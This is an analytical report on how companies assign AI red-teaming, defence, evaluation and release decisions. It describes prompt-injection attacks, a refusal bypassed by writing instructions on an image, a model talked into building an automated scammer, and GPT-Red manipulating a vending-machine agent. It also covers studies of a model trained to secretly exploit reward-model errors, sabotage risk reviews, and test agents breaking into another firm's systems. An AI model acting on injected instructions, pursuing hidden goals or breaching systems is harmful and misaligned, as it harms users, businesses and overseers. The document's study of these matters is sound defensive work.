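OWASP has since added a GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page presents as an eight-phase method. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the method begins with planning and scoping, when teams define their objectives, assemble the right mix of skills and set rules. A company that adopts the method still has to decide who does each phase.

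### Schemes for assigning risk

Large companies, particularly banks, often use the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes, to divide responsibility for risk. Managers who run an activity are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff advise those managers, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board, so that the people they check cannot overrule them.

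The model has no fixed place for a red team. A red team in the product department would be testing its colleagues' work, while one in the risk or security department can challenge that work from outside. Auditors may also hire a red team. A red team that writes a fix can no longer give an independent opinion on it, which is a good reason to leave fixes to the product teams, as Microsoft does.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies similar thinking to developers of the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to allocate responsibility for overseeing how the company manages systemic risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. In the arrangement that the Code offers as sufficient, a board committee or an independent body oversees risk management,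 and executives such as the head of research or the head of product own the risk. An executive who does not run research, product or similar activities, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring. Internal audit or an outside party can provide assurance.

The Code leaves decisions below that level to its signatories, including which engineers attack the model, which ones repair it and how the two groups share findings. A developer could comply whether it has a large red team or no team by that name, provided it does the testing and the right executives are responsible for the risk.

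The table compares NICE and the schemes that include a role for testing AI or a rule about who is accountable for its risks.

| Scheme | Roles | Reporting line | Where a finding goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, version 2.2.0 | No AI work role; AI security is a competency area | None for AI | No route for AI findings |
| US defence framework | Red Team Specialist, defence analysts, AI Test & Evaluation Specialist, AI Risk & Ethics Specialist | Different offices lead the red-team, defence and AI groups | To "appropriate personnel" and leadership |
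| Japan AI Safety Institute's guide | Attack planner, AI system expert, system manager, other stakeholders | The attack planner is independent of the system manager; senior management approves the plan | To the system manager, who plans and carries out the repair |
| OWASP's Guide | A mixed, permanent red team with partner teams | Urgent findings go up to senior management | To the partner teams, by a process that each company defines |
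| Three lines model | Managers, risk and compliance staff, auditors | Auditors report to the board | To the manager who owns the risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, assurance | Assurance goes to the board or an independent body | No route for single findings; an executive owns the risk |

### The refund under three schemes

The retailer's refund assistant is an example of how these differences matter in practice. After its repair, four hostile e-mails still worked, nobody had attacked the guardrail, and an unknown number of customers were blocked.

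Japan's guide makes the manager of the assistant responsible for all of this. An independent attack planner sends the e-mail about the kettle and, since money is leaving the company, warns the manager straight away. The manager estimates the possible loss and draws up a plan. Capping refunds at €50 could be the emergency measure and the guardrail a provisional one. A permanent measure might be to have a person approve any refund that an e-mail asks for. The manager also deals with the four leftover e-mails, and presumably with the blocked customers, because the plan has to take the effect on the business into account. The weakness is that the guardrail is untested. The red team's exercise is over, and the manager would probably have to propose another and find the money for it, even though it might show that the manager's own repair doesn't work.

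OWASP's permanent red team would still be there to rate the finding, perhaps as "high", run the repeated trials itself, recommend a filter and present the case to the security, risk and incident response teams. It would test again after the repair, since OWASP expects testing to continue for as long as the system changes, and it would routinely attack the guardrail. But nobody at the meeting would necessarily have the job of building the filter, whereas the company's incident chart would have shown who had to act if a thief had discovered the trick first.

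In the three lines model, the owner is whoever runs refunds, say the head of customer service. This person answers for both the money lost to thieves and the complaints from honest customers, so the same person weighs one against the other. Risk staff would question whether €1,000 per thousand hostile e-mails is a fair estimate of the loss. Auditors would later check that someone had signed the decision and that the alert for repeated refunds works. The head of customer service probably cannot write a guardrail and has to ask the engineers for one. If the retailer rents its model, the developer's staff are outside the retailer's three lines.

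### Where the lists really conflict

These schemes differ mostly because they describe different layers of the same work. NICE catalogues what people know, and the defence department catalogues jobs. Japan's institute describes a project with a beginning and an end, while OWASP describes how a standing team works with other teams. The three lines model and the Code of Practice assign responsibility for risk and leave the engineering to the company. The retailer could make the head of customer service the owner of the risk, run its exercises in Japan's 15 steps with a permanent team of OWASP's kind, and train its security staff in the NICE competency area. The only conflict would be the step in Japan's process that disbands the team.

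The two publishers disagree about whether to disband a red team after a test or keep it as a permanent department. Disbanding it is cheaper and suits a company with one AI product. Keeping it means that people who remember the old attacks are there when the model changes. Both publishers want repeated testing, but they differ on who should carry the experience from one test to the next.

A second conflict is over who measures how often attacks succeed. The defence department has a separate job for testing AI, but that job also includes adversarial attacks. OWASP has the red team do the measuring. Either way, the same people attack the system and calculate the success rate, which saves time but lets one team's blind spots affect both the attacks and the measurements. Neither OWASP nor the defence department requires separate evaluation staff like the retailer's.

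CEN's March draft conflicts with the three lines model on the role of auditors. The draft's AI Auditor conducts independent reviews and tests models for bias and accuracy, which is compatible with the three lines model. But the draft's training outline for this role also includes applying corrective measures after incidents and mitigations to reduce risk. An auditor who did this at work would later be reviewing their own repairs. The outline may only mean that auditors should understand how repairs work, and an employer who follows the three lines model would have to read it that way.

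The lists cover defence the least. Isnor's slides show five roles with AI in the title, for building AI systems, testing them, assessing their risks, encouraging their adoption and leading innovation. None is for defending an AI system while it runs. Japan's institute leaves defence to the system manager, with help from the security department, and OWASP relies on a company's existing incident response team. So an ordinary security analyst would be the one to see the retailer's refund alert at night. The NICE competency area is the closest thing to an official list of what that analyst should know about AI.

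## How AI developers say they divide the work

Companies that train AI models describe their own teams in research papers, blog posts and system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks published at its release. Unlike most role lists, these documents name teams that exist. But each company chooses what to publish, and outsiders can rarely check it. The descriptions also go out of date quickly as teams are reorganised and people leave. In one week in autumn 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and the company dismissed three safety researchers, according to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

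### The attackers

Microsoft has published the fullest account of an AI red team. It set up the team in 2018, building on its existing security red teams, to test products that other departments make. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues.

The team describes every attack using the same elements: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, their methods, the weakness that lets the attack work, and its impact. In one operation, the system was a service that used generative AI to process videos, and the actor was a hostile user. The testers scanned the service and found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video file to make the service access Microsoft's internal network. The service's operators updated FFmpeg and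 isolated it from the network. The weakness was not in the AI model, so a red team that only wrote prompts would have missed it.

Where possible, the team labels its methods with codes from two public catalogues of attackers' techniques, MITRE ATT&CK for ordinary computing and MITRE ATLAS for AI. Security staff already know ATT&CK, which should make the findings easier to pass on. When planning, the team first considers what damage an attack could do, then how an attacker could cause it. Simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones. For example, one image-reading model usually refused dangerous requests that were typed, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture.

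Microsoft's red team works with the company's Office of Responsible AI to define categories of harm, such as hate speech. It asks specialists to assess answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, because neither the testers nor another AI model can judge these reliably.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has recruited outside experts to test its most advanced models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results, and the experts then narrow or widen the list. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, misinformation and bias mattered more. Outsiders know things that OpenAI's staff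 may not, such as regional politics or laboratory safety, and they have less of a conflict of interest. Internal testers are useful in the early stages, or when legal or commercial secrecy prevents outsiders from taking part.

OpenAI also decides which version of a model the experts attack. Testing a model without safety training can reveal new abilities early, but such a model is awkward to use and its faults may be gone by release. Testing the finished product covers all of its protections, including user monitoring, but by then the public already has it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access may give an unfair advantage to testers with research or business interests in the field. ITPro later reported that OpenAI planned to hire whole red-teaming organisations.

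Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Frontier Red Team. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) describes how the company tracks whether models are becoming dangerous in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Much of this work is evaluation, because the team measures what a model can do for an attacker instead of attacking the model. Anthropic does not build all of these tests itself. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an outside partner built the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models broke into real systems. A second group, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, looks for faults in the company's own safety arguments. Its work is closer to red teaming in the US Army, where officers argue against a plan.

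Google's 2023 blog post *Google's AI Red Team* describes a team that works closely with the company's ordinary security red teams and adds knowledge of AI. Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models, also does its own red teaming, by hand and with software. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists red-team experts in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning, responsible AI and "integrity", the company's word for work against abuse on its platforms, as well as specialists in particular languages and regions. *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction* (2023), by Pearce and Lucas, describes a team of offensive security professionals and data scientists.

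Chinese developers tend to publish less about how they are organised. The *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in September 2025, has a long safety supplement covering benchmark scores, tests with jailbreak prompts, and a filter that checks conversations on the company's own service. The supplement does not describe how the work is divided among named teams.

### From findings to scores

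Companies also differ on whether their red teams do the measuring. At Microsoft, "partner teams" run the safety benchmarks. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a benchmark can only measure a kind of harm that somebody has already defined, whereas a red team can discover new ones. When the newest models seemed likely to be more persuasive, Microsoft's red team examined whether a criminal could use one for scams. The testers got a model to accept the task by telling it that nobody would be hurt, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to create an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. Findings like this can lead to a new benchmark.

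Microsoft's red team also does some measuring. To test an image generator for gender bias, it wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. PyRIT, the team's automation program, also helps it estimate how often a failure is likely to happen. The red team therefore shares some techniques with the partner teams that do evaluations, but it fits its tests to one product, while they run standard ones.

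OpenAI turns its red-teamers' work into evaluations. Each tester records the prompt, the model's answer, the type of problem, how risky it is and why. OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Finally, they use the testers' prompts as the starting point for automated tests that they can rerun on later models.

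For DALL-E 3, testers found gaps in the handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. Staff used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts from those the testers had written. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites each user's request before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI therefore used a second program, based on GPT-4, to check that this language model either refused the bad requests or rewrote them sufficiently. Testers of GPT-4o, which can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI built protections against this and a test that detects when the model departs from its preset voices.

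This is a more complete process for turning attacks into scores than the one Microsoft describes, and it would have suited the retailer's refund assistant, whose evaluation staff had to write their 200 e-mails themselves. It also gives OpenAI control of the most important step, the final judgement, even though outside testers may think an answer dangerous when the company's policy allows it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the two sides may disagree, and write that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold companies accountable for the risks it discovers.

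Anthropic's biology tests separate these jobs more clearly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how teams of participants worked on scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026, and graders scored their reports. Of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed the decision.

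### An attacker that trains the defender

In July 2026, OpenAI automated much more of its red teaming. *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The model specialises in prompt injection. It sends an attack, observes the response and tries again, much as a human red-teamer would.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by "self-play", in which the attacker and a group of defender models learn at the same time. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, for example part of a web page or the body of an e-mail, and what counts as success. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and still finish the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. After this training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to produce prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, a public model. It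 keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that criminals cannot use it.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios that differed from those in its training. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of them, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. It also attacked a real AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published the results.

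The target models also became harder to attack. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that inserts text resembling the target model's own reasoning. It worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI tested. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, that model was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might find a weakness that GPT-Red never tried. OpenAI still uses human and third-party red-teamers, as well as monitoring.

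OpenAI also checked that GPT-5.6 had not become safer just by refusing more work, and found that its ordinary abilities were unaffected. In the refund example, nobody made the equivalent check on honest customers.

OpenAI feeds GPT-Red's successful attacks straight into the training of its next model, without the written reports that a bank's teams exchange. This closes the gap between attack and repair for weaknesses that training can fix, but those in the surrounding software, such as Microsoft's outdated FFmpeg, still need an engineer. Google DeepMind had also used automated attackers against its Gemini models before GPT-Red, according to the Gemini 2.5 technical report (2025). In *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone*, published by the consultancy Gartner two days after OpenAI's announcement, Schmidt and Xu (2026) predict that such tools will become the baseline for AI vendors, though it was too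 soon for evidence of this.

### Defenders under other names

None of these companies calls its main defensive unit a "blue team". Anthropic's closest equivalent is its Safeguards team, which the company describes in *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025). The team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, engineering and threat intelligence, who write usage rules, help train the models, build filters and watch for abuse. Other companies use labels such as integrity, trust and safety, or security for their defenders. At Microsoft, defenders work in the teams that build the products.

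These teams mostly defend against people who misuse a model or attack it. Developers have also had to defend themselves against their own models, because AI agents now do much of their internal work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on monitoring its own models. Some monitors review the models' activity afterwards, while other measures act beforehand, for example by isolating models during training and blocking dangerous actions. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI said it would centralise its incident response after agents from one of its own tests broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

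When AI researchers do use the term "blue team", they often mean something other than a group of defenders. In *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (June 2024), Anthropic describes a "red team / blue team dynamic" in which one model generates attacks and developers then train a model to withstand them. The "blue team" here is a stage of training. In 2023, Meta named a collection of free safety tools "Purple Llama" because it covers both attack and defence, but it consists of software and tests rather than people.

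An experiment at Anthropic reversed the usual roles. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues formed a red team that deliberately built a flawed model. The red team trained the model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the "reward model", the program that scores a model's answers during training. The first step was to train it on invented documents describing such errors, for instance that reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. The model later exploited errors from the documents that it had never practised exploiting, which suggested that it had learned a general goal and not just specific behaviours.

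Four blue teams, who did not know the goal, then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded by examining the model's internal workings and training data and interviewing the model. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. Because only one team worked under these conditions, the experiment can't show that access made the difference, though the result fits the successful teams' reports that they found some of their best clues in the training data.

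The blue teams in this experiment were investigators, not defenders, and their work was closer to evaluation or an external audit. The red team built the weakness itself instead of attacking a system on its owner's behalf. The colours still made sense to the people involved because one side hid something and the other looked for it. But banks use the terms differently, so a reader who knows them from one setting would misunderstand them in the other.

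### Who decides on release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets out how the company handles model abilities that could cause severe harm, including those related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The Preparedness team runs or oversees tests of these abilities. If a model reaches the "high" level, the company must have adequate safeguards in place before release. A Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff reviews reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee has oversight.

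Anthropic has similar rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Zvi Mowshowitz, the third version gives the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, a chance to veto major advances in capability. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, so he reads it as a plan rather than a commitment.

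Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) assigns the decision on the most capable models to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 report describes "assurance" testers from outside the team that develops the model. They tell the developers their general findings but withhold the test prompts, so that nobody can train the model to pass. A Responsibility and Safety Council uses the results when it reviews a release. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more testing or demand further protections.

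| Developer | Who attacks | Who defends | Who measures | Who decides on release | Date of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Central AI Red Team | Product teams | Partner teams, with some work by the red team | Executives responsible for AI governance | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Outside experts, internal staff and GPT-Red | Teams that train models and build safeguards | Preparedness team, and staff who turn findings into tests | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | 2024 to 2026 |
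| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team, Alignment Stress-Testing team, outside testers | Safeguards team, and monitors for internal use of models | Frontier Red Team, alignment researchers and outside partners | Senior executives, the board and the trust | 2025 and 2026 |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Google's AI Red Team, DeepMind's own testers and automated attackers | Security and model teams | "Assurance" testers outside model development | Responsibility and Safety Council reviews releases | 2023 and 2025 |
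| Meta | Red team drawn from security, machine learning and integrity | Integrity and product staff | Development and red-team staff | A leadership team | 2024 and 2025 |
| NVIDIA | AI Red Team of security staff and data scientists | Product teams, helped by the red team | The team's post does not assign this | The team's post does not assign this | 2023 |

All six developers have specialists who attack AI systems, and five describe a separate group of senior people who decide on release. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues worried that internal red teams might never recommend blocking a release. Separating the roles partly addresses this concern, because the red team no longer has to make that recommendation. But the people who decide still work for the company and share its interest in releasing the model.

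The developers agree much less in the table's middle columns. Microsoft's attackers leave benchmarks to others, whereas Anthropic's Frontier Red Team spends much of its time measuring. Microsoft's product teams make the repairs, while OpenAI can train a repair into the model itself. These differences seem partly to reflect the companies' businesses. Microsoft builds many products, often on other companies' models, so a central attack team with many product teams around it makes sense. OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate on a few models that they can retrain. If so, a standard model of roles might need at least two versions, one for companies that train models and one for companies that mostly build products on them.

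### Outside evaluators

Besides its own attackers, defenders, evaluators and decision-makers, a developer may have external evaluators, who test its model or review its safety claims. The best-documented example is METR, a non-profit research group that has worked on Anthropic's risk reports.

Anthropic published its first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025 as a trial. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take on its own. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the main text and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Two of their colleagues at Anthropic reviewed it, and METR reviewed it from outside. Anthropic shared drafts with METR both with and without the passages that it would remove for publication, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also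 saw an unredacted version of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic had mostly represented its evidence clearly but could have done more analysis in places.

In October 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report on the danger that its models might pursue aims of their own in important work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contains more than the public one, and did not have employee-like access to the company. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed only minor wording and points of method.

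Two weeks later METR published a deeper investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers, according to a statement by the co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether any conclusions depended on them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the redactions cover most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but he defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would increase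 the risk that METR is worried about.

The accompanying review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Mowshowitz cites METR's findings in disputing Anthropic's later decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. METR can publish its view but cannot overrule Anthropic, and readers have to decide whom to believe without seeing most of the evidence.

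An outside review can still affect what a developer reports publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report broadly as the update described. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders' comments and a developer's planned response are both on record.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of risks from AI agents they use internally. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued that periodic reviews of a whole company were much more promising for this kind of risk than the current practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale. An agent can do harm inside a company long before its public release. If METR is right, the release decision, which the developers'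 documents treat as the main checkpoint, comes too late for some dangers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to "embedded evaluators", who would work inside the companies. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and speak to staff. It has named the consultancy Accenture as the first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the companies have not settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and that they retain considerable control over what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and is discussing trials with non-profit groups that would use their own money. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture and Anthropic have run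 a joint business group since December 2025.

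## What practitioners say in interviews

Staff who test AI systems sometimes tell researchers anonymously about things that a company's documents would leave out, such as a manager who wanted the attackers to lose. The interview studies are small and mostly cover attackers, so the defenders' perspective is largely missing.

### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren and colleagues published the most detailed study in November 2025. They recruited 17 people in China through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and asked the first participants to suggest others. The group included in-house and outsourced red-teamers, engineers who attacked systems alongside their main job, a product manager for a school-education product, five university researchers and an outside expert on crisis management. The participants' average age was 26, more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and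 only two were women.

The interviews took place online and lasted 46 minutes on average. Ren and colleagues asked about a typical working day, attack strategies, automated tools, reactions to harmful content, and how participants worked with colleagues before and after finding a risk. They used the first two interviews to improve the questions, and most of their counts cover only the other 15 participants. They call the defenders the blue team, as is usual in the West, although many Chinese organisations reverse the colours.

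Participants defined the job differently. The two outsourced testers described it as imitating hackers to find security flaws. A tester at a technology company said he was also there to see how people reacted. The crisis expert compared the work to content moderation.

Several participants both attacked systems and proposed repairs. One was the safety researcher who planned attacks and suggested improvements. Another was an engineer whose company makes an app for trying on clothes and make-up. Each day her team divided up the app, with her attacking one part and a colleague another, and then worked out where the faults were and how to fix them. Ren and colleagues attribute this mixing of roles to limited resources, pressure to work efficiently, and the constant adaptation that generative AI requires.

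They also identify three pressures that weaken red teaming: resistance to unwelcome findings, inertia, and a habit of doing only what regulators require.

Resistance has much to do with timing. Eleven participants said red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem means redoing finished work and may delay the launch. At the clothing app, early results did not meet Apple's App Store requirements, and staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

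Both outsourced testers described pressure to lose. One said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the blue team should win, to avoid trouble later. The other had tested a weather-forecasting system. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors linked to the AI, and generated reports of invented disasters. The managers first thought the reports might be useful for social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which was in the system's architecture.

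Red teams were also smaller and more junior than their opponents. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and in another case the red team was four part-time interns. The tester whose boss had hinted at the result said his red team felt social pressure because it was outnumbered. He needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to feed to the target, but good examples were scarce, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each one in many versions. After that, he said, the red team took the lead in the exercises.

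The regulatory minimum was often a list of forbidden words. The crisis expert, who tested a government chatbot, received four to five thousand terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion online. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms. At a social media platform, four people each watched for their own share of a list and did not discuss any wider goal. An employee of an e-commerce platform said her company would avoid being the least compliant on AI safety but aim to be "the second least", since regulators were unlikely to single it out and the safest product would give customers a worse experience.

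Ren and colleagues use "inertia" to describe red teams that find little because of how they work. One university researcher said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for bugs along the same lines as the defenders and become less creative. In another case, a manager told the crisis expert to avoid any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it, so nobody would learn whether they had.

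This study is weak evidence that closeness to defenders narrows the attackers' thinking, though the idea is plausible. The researcher who described it worked at a university, and none of the engineers who did both jobs is quoted making the same complaint. Two outsourced testers described the pressure to let the blue team win.

### Do the findings hold elsewhere?

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews conducted for Data & Society, an American research institute, nearly all of them between August and December 2023. The researchers also attended three public red-teaming events, including the 2023 competition at DEF CON. They recruited interviewees through their own networks and then through the interviewees' contacts. Nine of the 26 people listed worked only in industry, and the others included academics, government staff, contracted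 red-teamers and members of the public who had taken part in the events. The list gives each person's sector but not their country. The researchers asked interviewees about their experience of red teaming, the hardest problems in evaluating generative AI, and what makes an exercise succeed.

Here too, red teaming came late, but most interviewees thought it should. A cybersecurity specialist said that ordinary security checks come first and that red teams are for whatever those checks do not cover. An AI safety specialist said her team red-teamed only major releases, because doing it for every small change would be expensive and slow down experiments. Some interviewees objected. An expert in auditing algorithms said that people who test a product before release are not using it for everyday tasks, so they can't tell which failures will matter. He wanted a second study of real users after the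 release.

Some interviewees also complained of poor follow-up on findings. The cybersecurity specialist called much red teaming "kind of a waste of time", since developers had no process for acting on the results. The auditing expert had taken part in an exercise where the developers told him they might use his team's prompts to update their safety filters. Changes to the content policy seemed possible too, but he never learned whether either had happened. Singh and colleagues found that organisations rarely told their outside red-teamers what they had done about the problems.

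One practitioner at a company explained why a finding can take so long to have an effect. Colleagues resist changing a policy over a single example, so staff look for more cases to see whether there is a pattern. The existing policy applies if the harm is already known, but if it is new, someone has to define and label it, which he described as "excruciatingly long". Someone then has to measure how often it happens, while other problems wait. In his account, a finding goes through evaluation and governance before any defender gets it.

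The defenders may also be unable to act. A model developer said she could change the training data but not how a customer later adapted or used the model. A security specialist said the best fix is often in the software around the model, which another team may own.

The two studies together suggest that late testing and poor follow-up also happen outside China. The word lists are probably more specific to China, since government agencies helped to write them. Other companies might be as indifferent as the e-commerce company wherever regulators punish only the worst offenders, but one employee's remark isn't enough to show that. She thought companies that had entered the market early, such as Microsoft and Baidu, could spare more staff and computing power for security. Her account therefore fits companies trying to catch up better than it fits the leading developers.

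Interviews like these can show how a pressure works, but not how common it is. The weather example explains why a red team might stop looking, which a company's own report would be unlikely to mention. But both groups of researchers found participants through people they already knew or had interviewed, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. The count of eleven participants is not an estimate for the Chinese AI industry, and Singh and colleagues say they did not aim for a statistically representative sample.

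Their interviews are also three years old. OpenAI now trains its models directly on attacks by its own automated red-teamer, so at least for prompt injection, one developer has a way to use findings. Someone still has to read contractors' reports of less familiar harms.

### Attackers who keep the score

Red-teamers may also do the evaluators' job. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* argues that red teaming mainly covers risks that are easy to measure. It is based on interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations designed to make a model misbehave. The researchers listed 107 people who had worked on such datasets found on two public websites, ranked them by downloads, citations and similar figures, and invited 76. The 22 who accepted lived in eight countries, including the United States, Singapore, South Korea,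 India and China, and 15 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed, so the findings reflect universities much more than companies.

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how participants built their datasets, what they counted as harmful and how they judged the results. Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming as searching an enormous range of possible prompts for ones that work. They cared about the share of attacks that succeeded and how much of that range they had covered. The other two, who had a background in language processing, saw it as detecting predefined kinds of bad content, such as hate speech. Participants gave little sign of handing results to a particular defender, although several hoped their work would make models safer, and one cared most about fixing the weaknesses.

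The people who build a dataset also decide what counts as harm. Ten of the 22 participants reused other people's datasets and mostly adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. One removed 100 prompts about copyright from a well-known collection because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. Another, who was collecting prompts about social stigma, kept only the examples that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. None of the participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although one said that only a professional could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

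Judging whether an attack had succeeded was harder than one would expect from the participants' success rates. A model may refuse a request and then answer it in the next paragraph, or give made-up instructions for a bomb. One participant had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, too many for people to read. Most participants therefore relied on software to judge the answers, often another language model. Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only single messages, even though a model that refuses a blunt request may comply over a longer conversation in which the user hides their purpose. A company that checks its own model with a dataset from this kind of testing also adopts these choices, perhaps without knowing that a PhD student made them.

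CSET (2024) found a similar mixture of attack and measurement when it returned to DEF CON a year after the White House's competition. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* is based on talks and conversations at the conference, not structured interviews inside companies. It reports that "AI red-teaming" had mostly become shorthand for testing a language model with prompts, and that people put attacks on the model's surrounding software in a different category. Developers, security specialists and evaluators at the conference seemed to take this narrow meaning for granted, though CSET had criticised it in 2023.

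That year's competition had stricter rules. Participants attacked a single model and had to show that it departed from its model card, the document describing how it should behave. They also had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to cause the failure. A team of judges worked all weekend to read every report by hand. Participants measured the failures themselves, as OWASP recommends, but the judges decided which results counted. How companies fitted red teaming into the rest of their testing remained an open question for CSET.

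### Apart or together

Practitioners disagree about whether attackers should work apart from defenders or alongside them. Some say separation keeps the attackers independent. Others say working together is the only way to get anything fixed.

The university researcher's remark about falling into the defenders' trap is the most direct interview evidence for separating attackers from defenders. Singh and colleagues add that attackers who know a system well tend to concentrate on failures they have seen before. But their interviewees also thought that a tester who knows too little won't know where to look. Unlike an auditor, a red team is supposed to help the organisation it tests, so Singh and colleagues think its ability to think independently matters more than its distance from the organisation.

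The argument for joint work is that findings can get lost between separate teams. The auditing expert never heard what happened to his team's prompts, whereas the engineer at the clothing app could discuss the repair with the colleagues who had made the attack. The weakness of her team's arrangement was that it checked its own repairs.

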